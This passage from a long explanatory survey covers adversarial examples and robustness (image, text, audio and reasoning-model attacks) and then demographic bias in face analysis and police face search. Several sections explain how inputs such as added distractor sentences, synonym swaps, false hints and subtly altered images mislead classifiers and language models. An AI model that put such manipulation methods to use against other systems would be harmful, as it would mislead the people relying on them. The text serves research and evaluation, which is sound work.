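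The program has to keep searching for harmful changes, because those that harmed the network earlier may no longer do so. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of ordinary and altered digits, and its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect, leaving the error rate between 86 and 90 per cent. A fixed set of alterations also works poorly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave one network extra training with ten ready-made universal patterns, but a newly computed pattern still changed 76.2 per cent of its labels, down from 93.7 per cent.

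The table shows RobustBench's results for changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. Each row except the standard model shows the most robust entry of its year.

| Entry | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
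| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The standard network's two scores best illustrate what a test set can miss. It labels nearly 95 per cent of the pictures correctly, but the attack succeeds on every one of them. The best network of 2024 is about one percentage point less accurate on unaltered pictures and still fails on more than a quarter of the pictures under attack. The test also uses tiny photographs with only ten possible labels, and it covers only changes within the stated limit, so a network could pass it and still fail on a slightly rotated picture.

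### Real but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks use patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice. Most early explanations had treated adversarial examples as a malfunction.

They define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, scaled to average zero. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

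$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y \cdot g(x)] > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{d}\ y \cdot g(x+d)\right] > 0$$

A fragile feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training makes no distinction between fragile and robust features, since both reduce the error.

To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looked wrong:

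1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training photograph, they picked one of the ten categories at random and altered the photograph slightly until the network assigned it to that category.
3. They replaced the photograph's label with the category they had picked. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
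5. They tested the new network on the original test photographs, with the correct labels.

The new network was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the normal data. The visible content of the training pictures was unrelated to their labels, so the new network must have learned from the tiny changes. What it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

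The changes may have contained faint traces of ordinary features, such as a cat's outline. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment controls for this better. The researchers chose the new category by a fixed rule instead of at random, so that all dogs might be labelled "cats". A network that learned from the visible animal would then call every real dog a cat. The new network still scored 43.7 per cent. On a set of larger photographs, networks trained on the first and second versions scored 87.9 and 64.4 per cent respectively.

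In the reverse experiment, the researchers used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the training pictures so that they contained mainly the features this network relied on. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was much more robust than usual, which suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from the data.

If this account is right, using fragile features raises test accuracy, because they help classify the test photographs too. In this respect they resemble the asthma rule more than the word-order errors that HANS exposed. A network that uses every available clue to get the highest score will use the fragile ones as well. This would also help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often work on others, since networks trained on similar photographs will find similar clues. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation with five network designs.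 The better a design learned from the relabelled pictures, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network worked on it.

Fragile features do not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use them from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that such bugs could exist, citing Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues measured weak transfer with the basic attack, as one would expect if many of its changes exploit such blind spots.

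### More features than units

A newer explanation is superposition, the storing of features as overlapping patterns of activity. It lets a layer represent many more features than it has units, provided that few are active at once. Let a_i be the strength of feature i, and let v_i be its pattern, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. The layer's activity h is the sum of all the a_i v_i, and reading off feature j gives

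$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features that overlap with feature j. It stays small on ordinary images because most features are inactive, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. Suppose 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1 and the attacker gives each a strength of 0.1. Each adds 0.01, so together they add 1, as much as feature j at full strength.

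Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased the number packed into each unit and generally made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit. Superposition and robustness therefore affect each other in these small networks.

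The evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is less direct, because nobody knows how to change or exactly measure the amount of superposition in such a network. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. These rebuilt the activity of robust versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which suggests less interference. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but the activity of robust networks may simply be less complicated. They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351. A one-step attack raised it only to 128, so not every attack seems to activate many extra features.

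Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which changes should be most harmful. They used an artificial task in which each input counts as evidence for one class and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. This let them recalculate the right answer after every change. When the network had as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and the most harmful change for turning class j into class k followed from the network's weights:

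$$d \propto W^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

W contains the weights that turn the input into the layer's activity, and w_j and w_k are the patterns the network uses to recognise the two classes. The similarity between actual attacks and this prediction was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical and random changes score about 0.

The same experiments offer an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. Networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently when the inputs were unrelated to each other, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When evidence for certain classes tended to occur together, the networks ended up with nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

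On photographs, the theory works best when the network has few units to represent the classes. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and limited the size of the layer just before the output. When that layer had two units for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation was 0.16. The two-unit networks were also poor classifiers, with an accuracy of 58.7 per cent on unaltered images, compared with 89.3 per cent for the ten-unit networks. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

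Their artificial task cannot show whether superposition or fragile features explain adversarial examples, because it has no fragile features to learn. Every input is real evidence, so a network with enough room can answer correctly. Photographs, however, may contain fragile features that even a very large network would use. The relabelling experiment does not settle the question either. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the changes activate mixtures of useful features that happen to overlap, and that the new network learns from those. A decisive experiment would reduce superposition in a large image classifier without changing its data, which nobody can yet do.

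### Whether such a network could be understood

The simplest example of the linear account shows that a model with readable weights can be as easy to attack as a black box. Anyone can read the weights of the logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s, yet it got 99 per cent of the altered digits wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that the most harmful change to those digits does not look to a person as if it is related to 3s and 7s.

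Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on fragile features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. An attribution map that outlines a dog's ears might leave out faint patterns that affected the network's output just as much. On this view, a better explanation method would not be enough, and developers would have to change the training so that the network relies on features people recognise. The argument is strongest for explanations that point to visible parts of a picture. A researcher might be able to describe a fragile feature mathematically, but a doctor or a judge would learn little from the description.

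If superposition is the main cause, there is more reason for hope. People might be able to understand the individual features, and the difficulty would lie in separating them, which is the purpose of methods such as sparse autoencoders. Gorton and Lewis point out that adversarially trained networks tend to have units that match human concepts more closely, as one would expect if the training reduces overlap between features. Research on robustness and research on interpretability would then have much the same goal. However, a network that stores its features separately can store fewer of them.

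### Attackers and ordinary use

A common objection is that these small changes matter little in ordinary use. Nobody sets the sign of each pixel's error in a camera or scanner, and random errors shifted the output by only 0.015 in the linear example. The pneumonia and X-ray models could have harmed patients without an attack. For a hospital with no attackers, low robust accuracy is a poor guide to how many mistakes a classifier will make.

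The objection is weaker when someone gains from an error, such as a person trying to get a banned picture past a filter. That person does not need to see inside the system, because changes made for one network can work on another. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports that subtly altered images misled the commercial multimodal models GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with success rates of up to 97 per cent.

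If the fragile-features account is right and networks depend on faint patterns, an ordinary change that disturbs those patterns, such as a different camera or stronger image compression, could cause errors even without an attacker. But robust accuracy does not reliably measure that risk. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The standard network got 74.4 per cent right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent. Adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over many kinds of damage to the picture, but a developer who expects fog would still have to test the classifier on foggy pictures.

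## Added sentences, swapped words and altered speech

An attacker can change a pixel by an invisible amount, but even the smallest edit to a text replaces a letter or word. Readers can see the change, and it may alter the right answer. Researchers therefore have to make edits that preserve the right answer, then ask people to confirm that it hasn't changed. Without this check, a model's apparent mistake may be the correct answer for the edited text.

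### A distracting sentence

Rewording a text without changing its meaning is hard to automate, so in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang added a sentence to the text instead. They used SQuAD, a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where the answer is always a run of words from the paragraph.

In one example, a leading system had to name the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and it found the answer, John Elway, in the paragraph it was given. Jia and Liang then added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph. The system changed its answer to Jeff Dean, even though the new sentence is about a different man, number and game.

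A program drafted such sentences, and online workers corrected the grammar and threw out any that contradicted the right answer. Jia and Liang scored the answers by F1, which gives partial credit:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of the system's words that are in the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the system gave. If the system answers "Elway" when the correct answer is "John Elway", P = 1 and R = 0.5, so F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the table's 100-point scale.

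| Added sentence | Average of 16 systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| One chosen at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| The most harmful of up to five | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison with people. The last row counts only the worst answer to up to five versions of each question, and anyone answering several versions will occasionally make a mistake. Jia and Liang also checked 100 of one system's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could be taken as an answer to the question.

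The four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely seem to have looked for a sentence that shared words with the question and picked a phrase of the right type from it. In 96.6 per cent of their failures, the wrong answer came from the added sentence. They also did better when the paragraph repeated part of the question word for word. This method works on ordinary SQuAD questions because the paragraph seldom contains a second sentence that matches the question so well. HANS later exposed a similar word-overlap shortcut in language inference.

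Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, meaning that these systems failed to react to differences that mattered. The image classifiers had the opposite weakness and reacted to irrelevant changes.

A second attack added ten words of gibberish, chosen by trial and error against one system at a time. It cut the average score of four systems to 6.7. Gibberish chosen against one system usually left the others with scores between 45 and 61, so much of its effect came from quirks of a single network. The grammatical sentences worked much better across systems, as expected if the systems shared a shortcut.

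Training one system on altered paragraphs raised its score on similar ones from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang moved the distracting sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject names like Jeff Dean as answers.

### Swapping words for near-synonyms

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, looked for the opposite fault, where the label changes although the meaning stays the same. They attacked a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with a test accuracy of 90 per cent, and another that did language inference on SNLI with 83 per cent. A program replaced words with near-synonyms that fitted the sentence and, using only the network's outputs, kept the replacements that moved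 the network towards the wrong label.

One review included the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The network labelled it negative with 78 per cent confidence. After the program changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters", the network labelled it positive with 60 per cent confidence.

The attack succeeded on 97 per cent of the reviews that the network had classified correctly, and changed 14.7 per cent of their words on average. The network was right on 90 per cent of reviews before the attack, so its accuracy under attack was about 3 per cent. On SNLI, the attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time. SNLI sentences average only nine words, which leaves fewer words to swap.

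Twenty volunteers read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3 per cent of their judgements matched the original label. Without a figure for the unaltered reviews, it is unclear whether the other 7.7 per cent reflected ordinary disagreement or changes in the reviews' meaning. The volunteers noticed differences between the original and altered texts, rating the pairs 2.23 on average on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different).

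They did not check the SNLI examples, where a small shift in meaning matters more. In one, the premise describes a runner in purple striving for the finish line, and the hypothesis changes from "A runner wants to head for the finish line" to "A racer wants to head for the finish line". The network's answer changed to "contradiction", which is wrong even if a strict reader objects that not every runner is in a race.

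The film-review network had evidently learned something about individual words that did not extend to their synonyms. "Horrific" may be less damning than "terrible" in reviews because people also use it to praise horror films, though Alzantot and colleagues did not investigate this. Glockner and colleagues had found that inference networks often missed a one-word change that reversed the correct answer. The two experiments suggest that such networks distinguished only roughly between words that are interchangeable and words that are not.

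Retraining did not protect against these attacks either. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the training data, and the retrained network classified nearly all of them correctly but was no harder to attack on the test set.

Much larger models are still sensitive to changes in single words. *MSCR* (2025) reports that replacing one word in a mathematics question significantly lowered the accuracy of nearly all the twelve language models tested. One word can easily change the correct answer to a mathematics question, so results like this depend heavily on how well the researchers check that each replacement leaves the answer unchanged.

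### Speech transcribed as a chosen phrase

A sound recording, like an image, is a list of numbers, so an attacker can change all of it slightly. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used this method against DeepSpeech, a network that turns speech into text. They took 100 speech recordings and picked ten wrong phrases at random for each. In all 1,000 cases, they found a change that made DeepSpeech transcribe the recording as exactly the chosen phrase.

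They measured the loudness of the change d relative to the recording x in decibels:

$$D = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |d_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

The average was −31 decibels, so the peak of the change was about 3 per cent as high as the peak of the recording. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The changes ranged from about −45 to −15 decibels, or from 0.6 to 18 per cent, so listeners could probably hear the largest ones. Carlini and Wagner published the recordings for readers to judge but report no listening test, so their evidence that people would not be misled is weaker than the evidence from the two text experiments.

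The attack also worked on five-second clips of classical music that contained no speech. A somewhat louder change, averaging −20 decibels, made DeepSpeech transcribe the music as whatever sentence the researchers had chosen. A much quieter change made it transcribe real speech as silence.

Audio evidently did not have to sound like a voice for DeepSpeech to transcribe it. The system divides each second of sound into 50 slices and estimates which character belongs to each. Carlini and Wagner could make it produce 50 characters per second, far faster than anyone talks. Its training recordings contained no speech at such an impossible speed, so it was never trained to reject it.

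The results also show a limit of the linear explanation of adversarial examples. A single gradient step, which is enough to cause errors in many image classifiers, could make DeepSpeech transcribe a recording wrongly but could not make it output a chosen phrase, which took a long search with full access to the network's weights. The altered recordings stopped working when someone played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them again, so the attack posed little threat to voice assistants that receive speech through a microphone.

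### Reasoning models and irrelevant details

All these systems are obsolete. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could help them identify irrelevant details. Researchers have tested this mainly with mathematics problems, which have undisputed answers.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added remarks to school arithmetic problems that did not affect the answers. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model they tested became less accurate on such problems. The accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small model, fell by over 65 per cent, and that of o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model in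 the test, also fell significantly.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training problems contained only necessary information. A model could then do well by turning every number into an arithmetic operation, and this shortcut would not lower its score on a standard test written in the same way. They also hypothesise that current language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The kiwi problems cannot establish this, because a model may reason well and still misjudge which details matter.

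They also reported that models did worse when only the names and numbers in a problem changed, but this finding has held up less well. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the test on 15 small models. All of them did worse on the changed problems, but some only slightly. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported that Gemma-7B's score fell from 50.0 to 25.6 per cent, but in the repeat it fell only from 48.0 to 47.7 per cent.

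Stronger models now seem to ignore irrelevant remarks in simple problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the 100 school problems on which GSM-Symbolic was built. Irrelevant context made GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapse, but not that of the newer models o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A widely quoted result about cats and reasoning models is weaker than it sounds. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for text that made models fail when it was added to mathematics problems. Of the additions that misled the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, they found that only 60 per cent left the problem's meaning intact. From these they took three sentences that fit any problem: advice to save a fifth of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question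 such as "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

They report that the three sentences tripled R1's error rate, from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent. But they counted a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. Three tries at the unaltered problem, each with an independent 1.5 per cent chance of error, would produce at least one error 4.4 per cent of the time. The results for single sentences are more informative. The suggested answer doubled R1's error rate, adding three or four mistakes on the 225 problems. The cat sentence seems to have had no effect on R1, although the abstract gives it as an example that more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

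Longer distractions do more harm. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) put questions from eleven datasets alongside unrelated documents, unrelated chats or text written to resemble the problem. They removed any additions that helped with the answer. The table shows accuracy on problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition.

| Model | Nothing added | Unrelated document | Unrelated chat | Text resembling the problem |
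|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |

The competition has only 30 problems a year, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's losses come to one or two problems. Its accuracy fell much further on a task that requires combining facts from several documents, from 84 to 33 per cent when the added text resembled the question, but only to 81 per cent when it was an unrelated document. As in the Jeff Dean example, the added text did more damage when it looked like an answer.

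More reasoning does not always help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) hid simple counting questions among mathematical puzzle sentences. With five such sentences, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. This may be partly because models reason for longer on confusing questions. The pattern did not appear when the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning.

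The language of the problem may matter too. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20 per cent of their accuracy on school problems in Bangla when two irrelevant details were added. In *DAGGER* (2026), which also used Bangla problems, reasoning models lost less accuracy to irrelevant details than ordinary models did, but they still lost 14 to 20 points and wrote about five times as much text per problem.

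False hints are a harder test than irrelevant remarks. *Seirênes* (2026) trained a small model to write hints that begin with a correct step and then introduce an invalid one. The hints also misled GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not used in the training. A model that accepts such a hint has read the problem and followed the hint's reasoning. Its error is accepting an invalid argument, which is a different fault from matching words.

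The gap has therefore narrowed considerably for irrelevant remarks in simple English problems, but much less for text that looks like evidence. Most of the models in these tests date from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may do better, as results on trick questions suggest. On SimpleBench, a set of over 200 questions that includes many trick questions, nine people averaged 83.7 per cent and Claude Fable scored 81.9 per cent. The SimpleBench site has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model tested.

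### Easy questions, every time

A model can also answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and across all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8 per cent, with a range of 80.5 to 92.4.

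Much of that fall comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that answers 97 per cent of questions correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would get four in a row right 88.5 per cent of the time and sixteen in a row only 61 per cent. The measured average is high for a test that requires correct answers across both variants and repeats, which suggests that the errors cluster in certain families. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong, so models probably fail less often on easy questions in general.

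Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. The consistency score is more useful than the single-try score for someone who runs the same simple task thousands of times without checking the results.

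## Face analysis that fails darker-skinned women most

Face analysis software's mistakes are concentrated in certain groups of people, just as language models' mistakes on easy questions are concentrated in certain types of question. In 2017 IBM sold a product that judged from a photograph whether someone was a man or a woman. On a test with similar numbers of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men, it was right 88 per cent of the time, but it mislabelled about one in three of the darker-skinned women and almost none of the lighter-skinned men.

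A gender classifier assigns one of two gender labels to a face, while identification software compares a face with stored photographs to match it to a person. A high error rate on one task does not imply a high error rate on the other, so each needs its own test.

### Three commercial gender classifiers

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. None of the companies disclosed its training data, and their documentation gave no accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks.

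Those benchmarks contained few darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, whose parliaments had high shares of women. A dermatologist rated each face on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which is used to judge skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. They used skin type rather than race because skin colour varies widely within a race and racial categories differ between countries. The gender labels came from names, titles and appearance, and were limited to the two that the products offered.

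The table shows the share of each group that each classifier mislabelled.

| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines these rates as the share of a classifier's labels that were wrong. Its figures fit together only if they are the share of people in each group whom the classifier got wrong.)

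All three classifiers did worst on darker women, but skin colour alone does not explain the pattern. Face++ was as accurate on darker men as on lighter men. It mistook 0.7 per cent of all men for women, but 21.3 per cent of all women for men. Part of that gap may come from where the company set its threshold, the score at which the classifier switches from one label to the other. Moving the threshold would reduce errors on women but increase errors on men. Buolamwini and Gebru criticised the companies for not letting customers adjust it.

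Poor photographs could also have caused the gap, since the Rwandan and Senegalese portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the others. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both darker and lighter faces. The classifiers still mislabelled between 23.8 and 36.0 per cent of the darker women, compared with at most 5.7 per cent of any other group. Only 91 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned, so the low error rates for lighter people are rough estimates, but this does not affect the high rate for darker women.

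Skin colour may still not be the direct cause. Darker skin may correlate with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. Nobody outside the companies could check this.

### How the mix of faces changes the average

A classifier's overall error rate E depends on its error rate e in each group g and on that group's share p of the test set:

$$E = \sum_g p_g\,e_g$$

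A developer can therefore lower E without improving the classifier, by testing it on a larger share of people it already classifies well. IJB-A, a benchmark that the US government released in 2015, contained 500 public figures, most of them lighter-skinned men. The next table applies IBM's error rates to the mix of people in the new benchmark and in IJB-A.

| Group | IBM's error rate | Share of new benchmark | Added to overall error | Share of IJB-A | Added to overall error |
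|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 34.7% | 21.3% | 7.39 points | 4.4% | 1.53 points |
| Darker men | 12.0% | 25.0% | 3.00 points | 16.0% | 1.92 points |
| Lighter women | 7.1% | 23.3% | 1.65 points | 20.2% | 1.43 points |
| Lighter men | 0.3% | 30.3% | 0.09 points | 59.4% | 0.18 points |
| Everyone | | | about 12.1% | | about 5.1% |

IBM could have reported 95 per cent accuracy on the second mix with exactly the same product. This calculation assumes that the group error rates would stay the same on IJB-A's photographs, which are less carefully posed, so it shows only the effect of the mix. (A figure caption in the paper assigns the 4.4 per cent to another benchmark, Adience, but the text and the totals for darker people show that it belongs to IJB-A.)

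Scoring each group separately on IJB-A would not have helped much either. Only 22 of its 500 people (4.4 per cent) are darker-skinned women, and for a group that small Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 29 percentage points. The new benchmark includes about 270 darker-skinned women, which reduces the margin to about eight points.

Buolamwini and Gebru cite an estimate that LFW, then the standard benchmark for face recognition, was 77.5 per cent male and 83.5 per cent White. One system's developers had reported 97.35 per cent accuracy on LFW without giving separate figures by race or gender. IJB-A's makers wanted to improve on earlier benchmarks by including faces from many parts of the world.

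The companies fixed much of the fault once they knew about it. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after all three had released new versions. The error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent for Microsoft, from 34.5 to 4.1 per cent for Face++ and from 34.7 to 17.0 per cent for IBM. Overall error had fallen too. The paper also tested two companies that the first study had not. Amazon mislabelled 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos mislabelled 22.5 per cent. This suggests that being named in the first study prompted the other three to act, though two companies are a small comparison group.

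### Why false matches differ between groups

Identification software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and treats the pair as a match if the score passes a threshold. It can miss a true match (a false negative) or match two different people (a false positive).

In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, reported that most face recognition algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the two kinds of error have different causes. False negatives depend heavily on the quality of the photograph, and can occur when a dark-skinned person is badly lit. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, because an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another. This can happen when the training data contain too few faces from a group.

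To measure false positives, NIST compares good portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 such pairs match overall, then calculates the rate for each of 50 groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face comparison software, cites a March 2025 result in which the best-performing system's false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. A ratio between the two extremes of 50 groups can be huge even when both rates are low, so NIST also compares the worst group with the average.

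*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that NIST's September 2026 results changed the ranking of the best algorithms but still showed gaps between groups. Overall accuracy has improved a great deal. NIST slides with results up to 2026 describe "broad durable gains" and list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

### A police search that was right 3,510 times out of 3,513

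British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a security camera image, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run around 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database. The software, made by Cognitec, dates from an upgrade in 2021.

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports tests of this software for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteer actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among roughly 180,000 real custody photographs. The custody photographs were divided equally between Asian, Black and White women and men.

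In 3,513 searches, the database also contained another photograph of the volunteer. The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of these searches and second in two, and it could not process the picture in the remaining search. Accuracy was therefore almost perfect for every group.

That result covers only people who were in the database. A search with no threshold always returns the most similar faces, so if the suspect is not there, every face it returns belongs to somebody else. The laboratory ran another 3,914 searches for volunteers after removing their photographs from the database. It then calculated two rates for each threshold T:

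$$\text{hit rate}(T) = \frac{\text{searches that return the right person with a score above } T}{\text{searches for people in the database}}$$

$$\text{false positive rate}(T) = \frac{\text{searches that return anyone with a score above } T}{\text{searches for people not in the database}}$$

In the table, the group is that of the person in the submitted photograph.

| Threshold | Hit rate, everyone | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
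|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the average of 5.5 per cent for Black people is misleading, because the rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. The rate also varied by age, from 0.1 per cent for people aged 42 and over to between 2.2 and 5.2 per cent for the younger groups.

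The rate for Black women at this threshold was roughly 100 times the rate for White women. That ratio is imprecise because the standard error of the White women's rate, 0.1 per cent, is as large as the rate itself, as would happen if every false positive came from one woman's photographs. The ratio also falls at lower thresholds, to about 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.7, while the gap in percentage points grows. Even so, the difference between White people and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

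At a threshold of 0.85, the differences in false positives were too small to be statistically significant, and at 0.9 there were no false positives. But at 0.9 the hit rate was 97.9 per cent for Asian people, 91.3 per cent for White people and 86.9 per cent for Black people. The strictest threshold equalised false positives but left hit rates unequal, an example of how measures of fairness can conflict.

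Both this test and *Gender Shades* found the gaps from outputs alone. Buolamwini and Gebru sent photographs to commercial services and recorded the labels, and the laboratory ran batches of searches through the police product. The testers did not need to understand the network, but they did need many faces whose group they already knew. However, output tests do not show why a network treats a group differently.

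### Who appears in the results

A false positive mainly affects the stranger whose custody photograph the search returns, since that person may become a suspect. Most of these strangers belong to the same group as the person in the submitted picture, so the mix of people police search for influences whose photographs the search wrongly returns.

The laboratory used a threshold of 0.7 to estimate this effect. When the submitted photographs came equally from all six groups, 37 per cent of the false top candidates were Black women and 4 per cent were White men. When the laboratory weighted the photographs to match arrests, 9 per cent were Black women and 29 per cent were White men. It concluded that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

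Even so, the same arrest figures show how strong the bias is. Black women account for about 1 per cent of the arrests but 9 per cent of the false top candidates. White men account for 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the false top candidates.

These proportions may not hold in the real police database, which is about 100 times larger and has a different mix of people. If m is the chance that photographs of two different people match, and the software compares the submitted photograph separately with each of N others, the chance of at least one false positive is

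$$1 - (1-m)^N$$

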